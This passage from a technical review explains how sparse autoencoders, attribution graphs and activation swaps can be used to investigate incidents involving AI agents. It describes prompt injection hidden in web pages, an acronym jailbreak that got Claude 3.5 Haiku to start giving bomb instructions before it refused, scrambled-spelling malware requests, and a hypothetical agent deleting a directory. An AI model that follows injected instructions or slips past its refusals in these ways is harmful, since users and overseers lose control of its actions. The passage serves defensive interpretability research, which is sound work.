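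The Gemma Scope curves end at token 1,024. Delisle and Tan used passages of up to 2,049 tokens, but their figures combine all positions. Any claim about the error at token 50,000 is therefore an extrapolation to almost 50 times the range of the curves. The curves also come from ordinary documents, so even their flat part may not apply to an agent's session.

### Temporal structure in activations

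Several recent papers argue that SAEs are poorly suited to long texts because they treat tokens as independent. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) derives this independence assumption from the training loss. The loss for a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so no term connects one token with another, and the penalty for using features is the same at every position. Minimizing this loss amounts to finding the most probable feature strengths, assuming that the features on one token are unrelated to those on any other and that a typical token needs the same number of features wherever it occurs.

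Lubana and colleagues then checked these assumptions on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took activations at the same position $t$ in many different passages, scaled each to length one and estimated the number of dimensions they occupy:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\text{average of } (x_t^{(i)} \cdot x_t^{(j)})^2 \text{ over all pairs of passages } i \neq j}$$

An average squared cosine similarity of 0.01 gives an estimate of 100 dimensions. On text from the Pile, the estimate rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the activations within each passage. They conclude that activations late in a text contain more concepts.

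This conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, because the formula compares different passages. Suppose each activation contains one concept, drawn at random from 100 equally common ones at right angles to each other. Two activations then have a 1 in 100 chance of matching, so the average squared cosine is 0.01 and the estimate is again 100 dimensions, although each token needs only one feature. The rise may therefore come partly from passages becoming more different from one another as they go on. The average L0 of a JumpReLU SAE at each position would measure more directly how much a single token contains.

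Lubana and colleagues also found that a combination of the 500 preceding activations can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. An SAE can still capture context, because the current activation it encodes already includes whatever attention has brought forward from earlier tokens.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tests more directly whether earlier tokens can explain the error. Its method takes the feature strengths from an earlier token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the result to the current reconstruction. Using strengths from the preceding token removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the squared error for two SAEs on Pythia-160M and about 0.4% for two on Gemma 2 2B. Using strengths from 16 tokens earlier removed only about 0.02% on Gemma 2 2B. Strengths from unrelated documents gave no improvement, so the effect is real but very small. The method gives each feature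 only one weight and can't combine features, so a more flexible method might recover more.

Dictionaries designed to use earlier tokens haven't reduced the overall error either. The same researchers compared several designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each limited to about 20 newly active features per token:

| Design | Use of earlier tokens | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | None | 27.1% |
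| Temporal SAE | Training pushes a fixed group of features to have similar strengths on neighbouring tokens | 29.8% |
| Persistent SAE | Each feature keeps a learned share of its earlier strength | 27.5% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | An attention layer predicts part of the activation, and sparse features cover the rest | 37.7% |

Lubana and colleagues, who developed Temporal Feature Analysis, report better results for it, perhaps partly because they trained on twice as many tokens. In their tests, it explained as much variance as a standard SAE on web text (79%) and code (75%). These figures aren't broken down by position, so a design with memory could still help on late tokens without changing the average much.

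The stronger argument for these designs is about what the features represent. Lubana and colleagues split the activations for short stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the features of standard SAEs scored about 0.54 with the quick part and 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part. The predicted component of their method scored 0.75 with the slow part. The stories were at most about 100 tokens long, so this is evidence about neighbouring sentences, not sessions of thousands of tokens.

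*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment that comes closer to an investigation. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Gemma 2 2B read transcripts of another model's sessions, some of which contained an injected instruction. A classifier was trained on the features at the last token of the suspicious text, then applied to tokens up to 350 positions later. Features of standard SAEs were among the most accurate at the injection itself, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. The slowest 1% of Persistent SAE features kept a clearer signal.

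The researchers didn't retrain the classifier for later positions, so the standard features may still have contained the information in a different form. The slow features probably also did more than retain a trace of the injection. Among the example features listed for Gemma 2 2B, the most persistent keeps 91.8% of its strength per token, so without new activity it loses half in about eight tokens. A signal that lasts 350 tokens must therefore come mostly from features becoming active again, unless unlisted features are far more persistent.

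Investigators should examine the suspicious passage itself as well as the tokens before the harmful command. If a web page with hidden instructions entered the transcript 300 tokens earlier, the features that identify it may no longer be active when the agent acts.

### Why the error might rise at late positions

A higher error at token 50,000 than at token 500 could have three causes, which call for different responses.

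The activation may differ from those in the training data simply because the dictionary was never trained on positions that late. This is most plausible for models such as GPT-2, which add a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector. A dictionary trained on 64-token passages has never processed activations that include the vectors for later positions. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models instead encode the distance between tokens inside the attention calculation, so position affects the residual stream less directly.

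A late token may contain more information than an early one, and each piece too weak to get a feature adds to the error. With an L0 penalty of $\lambda = 4$, an ideal SAE drops any feature with a strength below 2. Dropping 5 orthogonal features of strength 1 from an early token adds 5 to the squared error, while dropping 20 from a late token adds 20.

**Drift in length.** Activations may gradually become longer or shorter over a long context. A JumpReLU SAE has fixed thresholds, so a change in length can change which features are active. Suppose an activation consists of two features at right angles, with strengths of 5 and 2, and both have a threshold of 1.8. The SAE reconstructs it perfectly. If the activation becomes 20% shorter, the strengths are 4 and 1.6, and the second feature drops out. If the mean activation is zero, the normalized error rises from 0 to 2.56 / 18.56, or about 0.14,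 although the content is the same. A TopK SAE would keep both features if $k$ is at least 2.

The evidence favours richer content as the explanation for the rise in error within the first 1,024 tokens. Lieberum and colleagues trained on all of these positions, so unseen positions can't explain their curves. Lubana and colleagues gave all activations the same length, so drift in activation length can't explain the growing number of dimensions they measured. But drift could still contribute to the error itself, and beyond the training length all three causes remain possible.

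The investigator can separate them with these checks:

| Check | Unseen positions | Richer content | Drift in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare dictionaries trained on short and long passages | Only the short-passage dictionary has the higher late error | Both have it | Both may have it, but less so for the long-passage one |
| Change the earlier text but keep the position | Little change | Error depends on the earlier text | Little change, unless the length also changes |
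| Rescale late activations to the usual length at token 500 | Little change | Little change | Normalized error returns to about its early level |

The first check, training another dictionary, takes the most compute. A version that takes less is to plot the existing dictionary's error on both sides of its training length. If the error is flat up to token 1,024 and then climbs, unseen positions are a likely cause, because neither the content nor the length of activations would be expected to change there. For the last check, the investigator should rescale the activation's difference from the mean and run the encoder again, because dividing the old error by a different number wouldn't change which features are active.

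### The moved-passage test

An investigator can measure the effect of position by placing the same passage at token 500 and at token 50,000 and comparing the reconstruction errors. Because the passage's tokens are identical in both places, the kind of text and the individual words can't explain a difference in error.

The passage might be a 400-token tool output from the incident. The investigator runs it after 500 tokens of ordinary text, then after 50,000 tokens of ordinary text, and compares both with the original transcript. The start-of-text token and system prompt stay at the beginning each time. These invented figures show two possible results for the mean normalized error:

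| Text before the passage | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens of ordinary text | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50,000 tokens of ordinary text | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| The original transcript, up to token 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In result A, moving the passage hardly changes the error, so the high error in the transcript comes from the earlier content of the session. In result B, a long stretch of ordinary text raises the error almost as much as the transcript does. In that case, the investigator should treat the error as typical of late tokens and compare it with the error in other sessions of similar length.

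Result B doesn't show which of the three causes is responsible. The investigator can repeat the test with different ordinary texts, such as one long novel and a mixture of short articles. If the error varies a lot between them, content matters more than position. Repeating a single paragraph thousands of times is a poor substitute, because a model handles exact repetition differently from ordinary text.

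The earlier text can also leave traces in the moved passage. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Most of the strongest features switched on and off at the boundaries, but some stayed active in later, unrelated texts, which the researchers take as a sign that the model may retain earlier context. It is therefore sensible to test the passage after several different texts and to report its first 50 or so tokens separately, since a sudden change of subject may affect them most.

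One passage isn't enough for a reliable result. The investigator can also calculate the change in mean error for 30 passages from ordinary sessions and check whether the change for the incident passage is unusually large. The computation is manageable because the model processes the long text only once per run, and the investigator saves activations only for the passage.

The test also requires a model that accepts texts this long. Gemma 2 takes at most 8,192 tokens, so an investigator can use the original Gemma Scope SAEs to test token 8,000 but not token 50,000. Llama 3.1 and the larger Gemma 3 models accept about 128,000 tokens. For an incident in a long session, the later test position should be where the harmful command occurred, since the investigator would again have to extrapolate from a result at token 8,000.

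## Error nodes in attribution graphs

A large error vector matters for an incident only if it influenced the output. An attribution graph estimates that influence for one output token by dividing the token's score among the features and error vectors that contributed to it. Most later work builds on the version that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed using a cross-layer transcoder.

### Building a graph

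The method begins with a replacement model, in which the transcoder's predictions substitute for all MLP outputs and the attention layers are unchanged. On its own, this model is only a rough copy of the original, because a wrong prediction at one layer changes the input to the next and the errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, using prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest transcoder, the replacement model predicted the same token on about half of these prompts.

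To build an attribution graph, researchers correct the replacement model on the prompt they want to explain. They reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from earlier ones, and the denominators the model uses to rescale its vectors. They also add the error vector to each predicted MLP output. All activations and the output then match the original model's exactly, though only on this prompt.

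After these corrections, the raw score of every feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error vectors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ is:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the feature's strength, and the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of strength changes the later node's score through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. A feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.

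Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total arriving at the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If $A$ is the matrix of shares, the sum over paths of every length is:

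$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning the graph then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

### Why the trail ends at an error node

The graph has one error node for each MLP at each token. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so a 20-token prompt has 17 × 20 = 340 error nodes. An error node's contribution to a later feature is easy to calculate because the error vector is known. The researcher carries the vector forward through the fixed attention patterns and takes its dot product with the later feature's detector.

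A feature has its own detector, so its score can be split into contributions from earlier nodes. An error vector has no detector, so there is no similar way to calculate what contributed to it. Something in the prompt caused the error, since the MLP computed its output from the residual stream, but the graph treats the error vector as a constant. Error nodes therefore "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues write, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

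The corrected replacement model can respond wrongly to changes, such as a researcher turning off an early feature. Later features in this model respond, but the error vectors keep their old values, even though they could change in the original model.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the influence runs through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the output from the input tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) define the scores in the same way.

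Consider a small graph in which the output draws 0.6 of its input from one feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature draws 0.7 of its input from the input tokens and 0.3 from another error node. Three paths lead to the output:

| Path | Share of the influence |
|---|---|
| Input tokens → feature → output | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Error node → feature → output | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Error node → output | 0.40 |

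The replacement score is 0.42. Every path traced backwards ends at an input token or an error node, so the remaining 0.58 is the influence of the error nodes. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.6:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.64$$

This calculation includes only nodes that have inputs. Code that also counted input tokens and error nodes as fully explained would give 0.78, so an investigator should compare scores only if the same code produced them.

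The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows as paths get longer. If every node on a chain draws 90% of its input from nodes other than error nodes, the completeness score is 0.90 at any length, but after five steps the replacement score is only 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Path length helps explain why cross-layer transcoders score better than transcoders that each cover a single layer. On one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the single-layer one.

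Both scores use absolute values, so they don't distinguish promoting an output from suppressing it, which matters when an investigator compares prompts. Suppose an output receives 3 from a feature, 4 from one error node and −4 from another. The two error nodes cancel out, but the feature still gets only 3/11 of the influence, or 27%. Setting negative edges to zero, an alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, would give it 3/7, or 43%.

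A high score also doesn't mean a graph is easy to understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, although single neurons are hard to interpret. Having more active features also tends to raise the score. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction error of four designs but the second-highest replacement score, which the paper attributes to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others. Neither score shows whether the transcoder's features reproduce the mechanism the model uses.

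"Completeness" can refer to different calculations. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors. On one acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 nodes that the default setting keeps, and to 0.58 with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that the completeness score on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, counts only features that the user has sorted into groups, so it partly measures how much sorting the user has done.

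### Results for the 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for the 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error is almost twice as high, at 21.7%.

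They computed graph scores on 260 short passages of ordinary text for the 18-layer model, but published the averages only as a plot. They give no graph scores for Haiku. The table has their scores for one example prompt, along with scores from *Cross-Layer TopK* and *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders.

| Source | Model or dictionary | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
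|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder | One | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, single-layer transcoders | The same one | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Its own design, 360 active features per token | 100 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer transcoders | Not specified | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |

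Even in these favourable cases, error nodes account for between a fifth and two fifths of the influence when the transcoder is cross-layer. A replacement score of 0.6 on an incident prompt is therefore no reason to think the prompt is unusual.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Haiku and estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call this hard to quantify and note that their published examples are successes, each of which captures only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The estimate rests on their own judgment, and they chose the prompts. The success rate on incident inputs could be lower, because an investigator can't choose an easier prompt.

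One of the successes is the analysis of a jailbreak. The prompt contained four unrelated words whose initials spell "bomb", then asked Haiku to put the initials together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to give instructions before it refused. In the graph, separate features for the letters promoted parts of the word, and the parts came together only in the output. Before it wrote the word, the model had apparently not recognised that the request was about bombs, so nothing triggered a refusal. It then finished its sentence before refusing, which Lindsey and colleagues attribute to pressure to keep the text grammatical.

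Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme word before Haiku had begun the line in only about half of the rhyming poems it wrote. They suggest that the model may not always plan ahead, or that the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words. These explanations can't be distinguished from the graphs alone.

### Attention, inactive features and long prompts

A graph can have a high replacement score and still leave out the decisive step, because it doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The model chose (B), 1945, and the graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The replacement and completeness scores both count influence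 that travels through a fixed attention pattern as explained, so neither reflects this gap.

If an agent obeys a prompt injection hidden in a web page, the graph may trace the harmful command back to the words of the injected instruction, but it won't show why the model attended to those words instead of the user's request.

The graphs also omit inactive features, but some incidents happen because a feature was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. A graph for a wrong answer doesn't show the suppressed features unless the researcher adds them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts with known and unknown names. After an incident in which a model failed to refuse, an investigator could similarly compare the prompt with a close variant that the model refuses.

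On long prompts, some of the influence attributed to error nodes may come from nodes that the software hasn't traced. To save computation, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes trace only the most influential nodes and count all the others as errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features. With 235 active features per token, a transcript of 10,000 tokens has 2.35 million active features, so a graph with this limit would include about 0.3% of them. If the replacement score keeps rising as the investigator traces more nodes, the influence attributed to errors isn't yet evidence about the dictionary.

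Der and colleagues propose making graphs of long conversations smaller by training SAEs on the average activation of each turn, so that each node describes a turn instead of a token. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, this reduces the number of candidate nodes from about 128,000 to about 5,000. They applied the method to a 14-turn conversation in which a chat model first refused, then complied and finally wrote repetitive nonsense, and traced the output to a feature for jailbreak attempts. That feature didn't appear in a graph of token-level SAE features combined over each turn. However, their turn-level SAEs had lower replacement and completeness scores than the token-level ones. Averaging over a turn can also hide a single decisive token, such as the name of the directory that an agent deleted.

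### Do error nodes matter more on unusual prompts?

Researchers often assume that error nodes have more influence on rare or unfamiliar prompts. In a well-known example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, scrambling the letters and capitals in the words that described the task, and the model refused. Almost all nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph couldn't trace the origin of the refusal features that were active just before the reply. Ameisen and colleagues call this unsurprising because the prompt differs so much from typical ones.

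The "bomb" prompt was also strange, but it used common words, which the transcoder probably had features for. Comparing the two prompts suggests that familiar tokens in an odd combination are easier to trace than garbled ones, though two hand-picked examples can't establish this.

A literature search found no study that compares replacement or completeness scores across types of prompt, such as ordinary text, code and jailbreaks, though four papers come close to doing so.

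The strongest evidence comes from changing the model rather than the prompt. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B through small changes to its weights, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They built attribution graphs before and after each edit with the same cross-layer transcoder, without retraining it. Over 20 edits, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed noticeably on prompts about similar, unedited facts.

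The wording of the prompts was ordinary in both cases, so the drop must come from the model computing something that the transcoder hadn't learned to predict. Friedman and Song also trained the transcoder further on the edited model's activations for general encyclopedia text, but the replacement score didn't recover. A transcoder from before a model's last round of fine-tuning may therefore fail in the same way, and average scores can hide such a local failure.

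Der and colleagues found evidence against a simple link between long prompts and low scores. In their graphs for 300 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, split equally among 2, 4 and 6 turns, both scores rose with the number of turns. They suggested possible reasons but tested none. Their graphs use SAEs at four layers instead of transcoders for every MLP, and the conversations came from the same collection as the training data. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent's transcript with thousands of tokens of tool output.

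Unfamiliar text clearly raised reconstruction error in SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns. At layer 21, their error was 8.8% of the average squared activation length on assistant turns and 27.2% on user turns. Training on both lowered the error on user turns to 10.1% without raising it on assistant turns. An investigator who used the SAEs trained only on assistant turns would find unusually large error vectors on the user's request, even if the request was ordinary.

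The closest study to this subject is *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026). They compared graphs for 30 pairs of harmless and jailbreak prompts in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, but didn't compare the influence of error nodes between the two groups. Only 4 of the 30 jailbreaks worked. In those cases, turning off the three features that had emerged most strongly under attack never made the model refuse again. They conclude that the attacks work through many features at once, but the attacks could also have worked through the error vectors. Their transcoders had only 4,096 features per layer, and the model's output changed beyond recognition when they left out the error nodes.

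Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to recognise wrong reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from other properties of the graphs, such as the number of influential features. Its AUROC was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on written maths problems, and the patterns that indicated a mistake differed between tasks. They define their graphs without error nodes, so these results don't show how the unexplained share varies with the task.

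The assumption is plausible but untested. Error vectors are often larger on unfamiliar text, but the output may not depend on the tokens where the error is large. An investigator can check a case by writing the same request in plain and in scrambled spelling, then comparing the replacement scores for the first token of the reply. If the model refuses the plain version but complies with the scrambled one, the investigator should also compare graphs for the same output token, because a different reply alone changes the score.

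### Reading a graph after an incident

An attribution graph explains one output token, which the investigator has to choose first. For a coding agent that deleted a directory, this is the first token that distinguishes the delete command from the alternatives. Its score alone can mislead, because many nodes raise the scores of several commands at once. Suppose an error node adds 3.0 to the score of the delete token and 2.9 to the score of the token for listing files. It strongly raises the delete token's score but adds only 0.1 to the difference between the two. It is therefore better to trace this difference, which is also a sum of the nodes' contributions.

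Next, the investigator compares the replacement score with the scores of ordinary commands from the same system, as with the normalized error. The target tokens, prompt lengths and number of traced nodes should match. A low score on its own doesn't reveal much, so the investigator should also add up the influence of the error nodes on each part of the transcript. These invented figures show a possible result:

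| Location of the error nodes | Incident | Average for ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Template tokens | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| User's instructions | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Directory listing from a tool | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Last tokens before the command | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The replacement score is 0.35 for the incident and 0.55 for ordinary commands. Nearly all of the difference comes from the directory listing, so the investigator should look there first. The error nodes on template tokens have about the same influence in every session, so they don't help explain this one.

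The investigator then follows the edges out of the error nodes on the listing. If most of them lead to a feature with a clear label, such as one for temporary files, the graph still explains part of the deletion. The model apparently treated the directory as temporary, though the graph can't show which part of the listing caused this. If the edges lead straight to the output, the dictionary has no feature that describes the step. The sign of each edge also matters, because an error node that made the deletion less likely can't have caused it.

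The information in an error node may come from a token before the one where the node appears. Attention may have moved it from the user's instructions to the listing, or from the listing to the last token, before an MLP processed it. An influential error node on the last token could therefore reflect anything earlier in the transcript.

All of these shares are calculated, and the evidence that they match real effects comes from a test on features. Ameisen and colleagues turned off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence calculated in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the same order. The test didn't include error nodes, so a large influence from an error node is a reason to run an experiment on the model itself.

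## Testing whether the behaviour runs through the unexplained part

To find out whether the harmful output depended on the error vector, the investigator has to change that vector inside the model and see what happens to the output.

The size of the error can't settle the question, because the effect also depends on its direction. Let $m$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers a delete command to a harmless one. If the error vector changes by a small amount $\Delta e$, the number changes by about:

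$$\Delta m \approx \nabla_x m \cdot \Delta e$$

The gradient $\nabla_x m$ gives the change in $m$ per unit change in each entry of the activation. By this formula, a short error vector along the gradient can have a large effect on $m$, even though a long one at right angles to it has none.

### Swapping features and error vectors

The swap test uses a matched input, a text that is as similar as possible to the incident input but doesn't lead to the behaviour. The investigator replaces parts of the incident activations with the corresponding parts of the matched input's activations.

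As in an attribution graph, a good measure of a coding agent's behaviour is the log-probability of the token for the harmful command minus that of a harmless alternative. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure for grammar, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" on the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers".

The matched input might be the same transcript with one line of tool output changed. It should have the same number of tokens, so that each token has a counterpart. The investigator records the activations on both inputs at one layer and splits each into a reconstruction and an error vector. Unprimed symbols stand for the incident input and primed ones for the matched input:

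$$x = \hat{x} + e \qquad\qquad x' = \hat{x}' + e'$$

The investigator now reruns the incident input three times. The activations are $\hat{x}' + e$ when only the features change, $\hat{x} + e'$ when only the error vector changes, and $x'$ when both do. These invented scores show a possible result for an agent that chose between deleting a directory and listing its files:

| Features from | Error vector from | Score | Drop from 4.0 | Share of the gap |
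|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident input | Incident input | 4.0 | | |
| Matched input | Incident input | 3.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Incident input | Matched input | 1.2 | 2.8 | 70% |
| Matched input | Matched input | 0.0 | 4.0 | 100% |

The error vector accounts for 70% of the gap between the two inputs and the features for 25%. The remaining 5% is an interaction, which appears only when both change together. The delete command was originally about 55 times as likely as the list command. Swapping the features alone reduced this ratio to 20, and swapping the error vector alone reduced it to about 3. An investigator who examined only features at this layer would miss most of the cause.

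These shares depend on the scale of the score. If the two commands together have a probability of nearly 1, the probability of deleting is 98% at first, 95% after the feature swap, 77% after the error swap and 50% after both. On this scale, the error vector's share is 44%, the features' share is 6% and the interaction is 50%. The difference in log-probabilities is the better choice because probabilities close to 1 hide part of each effect.

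The same four runs also cover the opposite direction, which starts from the matched input. Inserting the incident's error vector raises the score from 0.0 to 3.0, or 75% of the gap. Inserting the incident's features instead raises it to 1.2, or 30%. The two directions agree closely here because the interaction is small.

The two readings match only if the swap covers the residual stream at every token. Later layers then get no other input from earlier ones, so swapping both parts must reproduce the matched score exactly, which provides a check on the code. If the dictionary covers only MLP outputs, the rest of the residual stream keeps its incident values. Swapping both parts then closes only some of the gap, and the investigator should report how much.

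### Choosing layers and tokens

Each result applies only to the layer tested, because the same information can be in the error vector at layer 10 and in a clearly labelled feature at layer 18. The test is therefore worth repeating at several depths. Once a layer shows a large effect, the investigator can look for the tokens responsible.

Testing every location separately takes too long, since a 10,000-token transcript and a 26-layer model would require 260,000 error swaps. Marks and colleagues instead use the gradient formula, called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* explains that this is easy for error vectors because they are added to the reconstruction, so their gradient equals the gradient of the whole activation.

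Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for features and error vectors, except in the first MLP and the early residual stream layers, where they were too low. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values improved the estimates considerably. An investigator can use them to choose locations, then confirm the most important ones with real swaps.

### When the shares don't add up

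The interaction was small in the example, but it can be larger than either separate share. These invented results all start from a score of 4.0 and end at 0.0 when both parts change:

| Pattern | Score after feature swap | Score after error swap | Feature share | Error share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly separate effects | 3.0 | 1.2 | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Either part is enough | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% | 10% | 85% |
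| Both parts are necessary | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% | 95% | −85% |

If either the features or the error vector alone is enough to produce the behaviour, turning off the responsible features barely changes it, and the investigator may wrongly dismiss them. If both are necessary, turning off the features stops the behaviour, and the investigator may not notice that the error vector was also needed.

A threshold in the model's response can look like the pattern in which either part is enough. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated residual stream activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, in random directions without changing their length. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial vectors. *Activation plateaus* (2025) describes the same phenomenon when moving gradually from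 one real input's activation to another's. The output can change little for most of the way and then change suddenly.

Swapping only the features, or only the error vector, may leave the activation on the plateau. To check for this, the investigator can move the activation from its incident value to its matched value in ten equal steps. If the score stays near 4.0 for seven steps and then drops sharply, the shares measured by the two separate swaps mostly reflect the threshold.

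### Evidence from sparse feature circuits

The best evidence that language models use the unexplained part comes from a study of simple grammar. Marks and colleagues examined how Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". They used SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and treated every feature and error vector as a node. A sparse feature circuit consists of the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a chosen threshold.

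To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value for that position and measured the score $m(C)$. They compared this with the score of the full model, $m(M)$, and the score with all nodes at their averages, $m(\emptyset)$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the averages. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma 2 2B.

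Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits and limited how faithful even large ones could become. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. They plot these results but don't list the values. The difference is consistent with the splicing results for the Gemma models.

In the 2024 version, the errors of the Pythia SAEs accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance, so even small errors can have a large effect. However, the researchers removed the error nodes from many layers at once, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributes.

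The features were necessary too. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the correct verb choice, even with every error vector left in place. The behaviour on this task therefore seems to need both features and error vectors, so a search through features can succeed and still give an incomplete explanation. The 2024 version also notes that error nodes generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better.

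### Removing error nodes and restoring features

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* (2025) looks more closely at the error nodes in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". It focuses on the last token, which had the most influential error nodes.

They first found that the faithfulness score is unreliable when the model has no clear preference between the two verbs, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the full model scores 0.3, the averages 0.1 and the circuit 0.9, the faithfulness is 4, which is meaningless. They kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model preferred the correct verb by a score of more than 4. On these prompts, the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on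 the rest. The filter makes the measurements more stable, but the results then apply only to prompts on which the model is confident.

In the main experiment, the researchers set the residual stream error nodes on the last token to their averages in all but the last two layers, which reduced the model's faithfulness to 0.13. They then reset selected features to their values from the undisturbed run. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between roughly 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the variant. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 had little effect. In their summary, the researchers describe the damage as completely reversible, but faithfulness reached 1.0 only when they set the error nodes to zero instead of their averages and restored 100 features per layer.

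The result suggests that the error vectors in earlier layers help to compute features that the dictionary does capture later. The restored values came from a run with the error vectors intact, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could compute these features without them. The researchers considered several explanations:

- **Cross-layer superposition.** The model may build up a feature over several layers. The SAEs would then capture only the finished feature, and the error vectors would contain the intermediate steps. The researchers favoured this explanation and had expected a single "plural subject" feature at layer 18 to restore the behaviour, but it took a larger group.
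- **Missing features.** The error vectors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs haven't learned. This would explain why restoration was only partial, since some of these features could affect the output by other routes. The researchers found it odd that about 12 SAEs in a row would miss the same features for such a common task.
- **Redundant features.** The error vectors may contain older versions of features that the model has since largely replaced. Removing them did so much damage, however, that they are unlikely to be only a backup.

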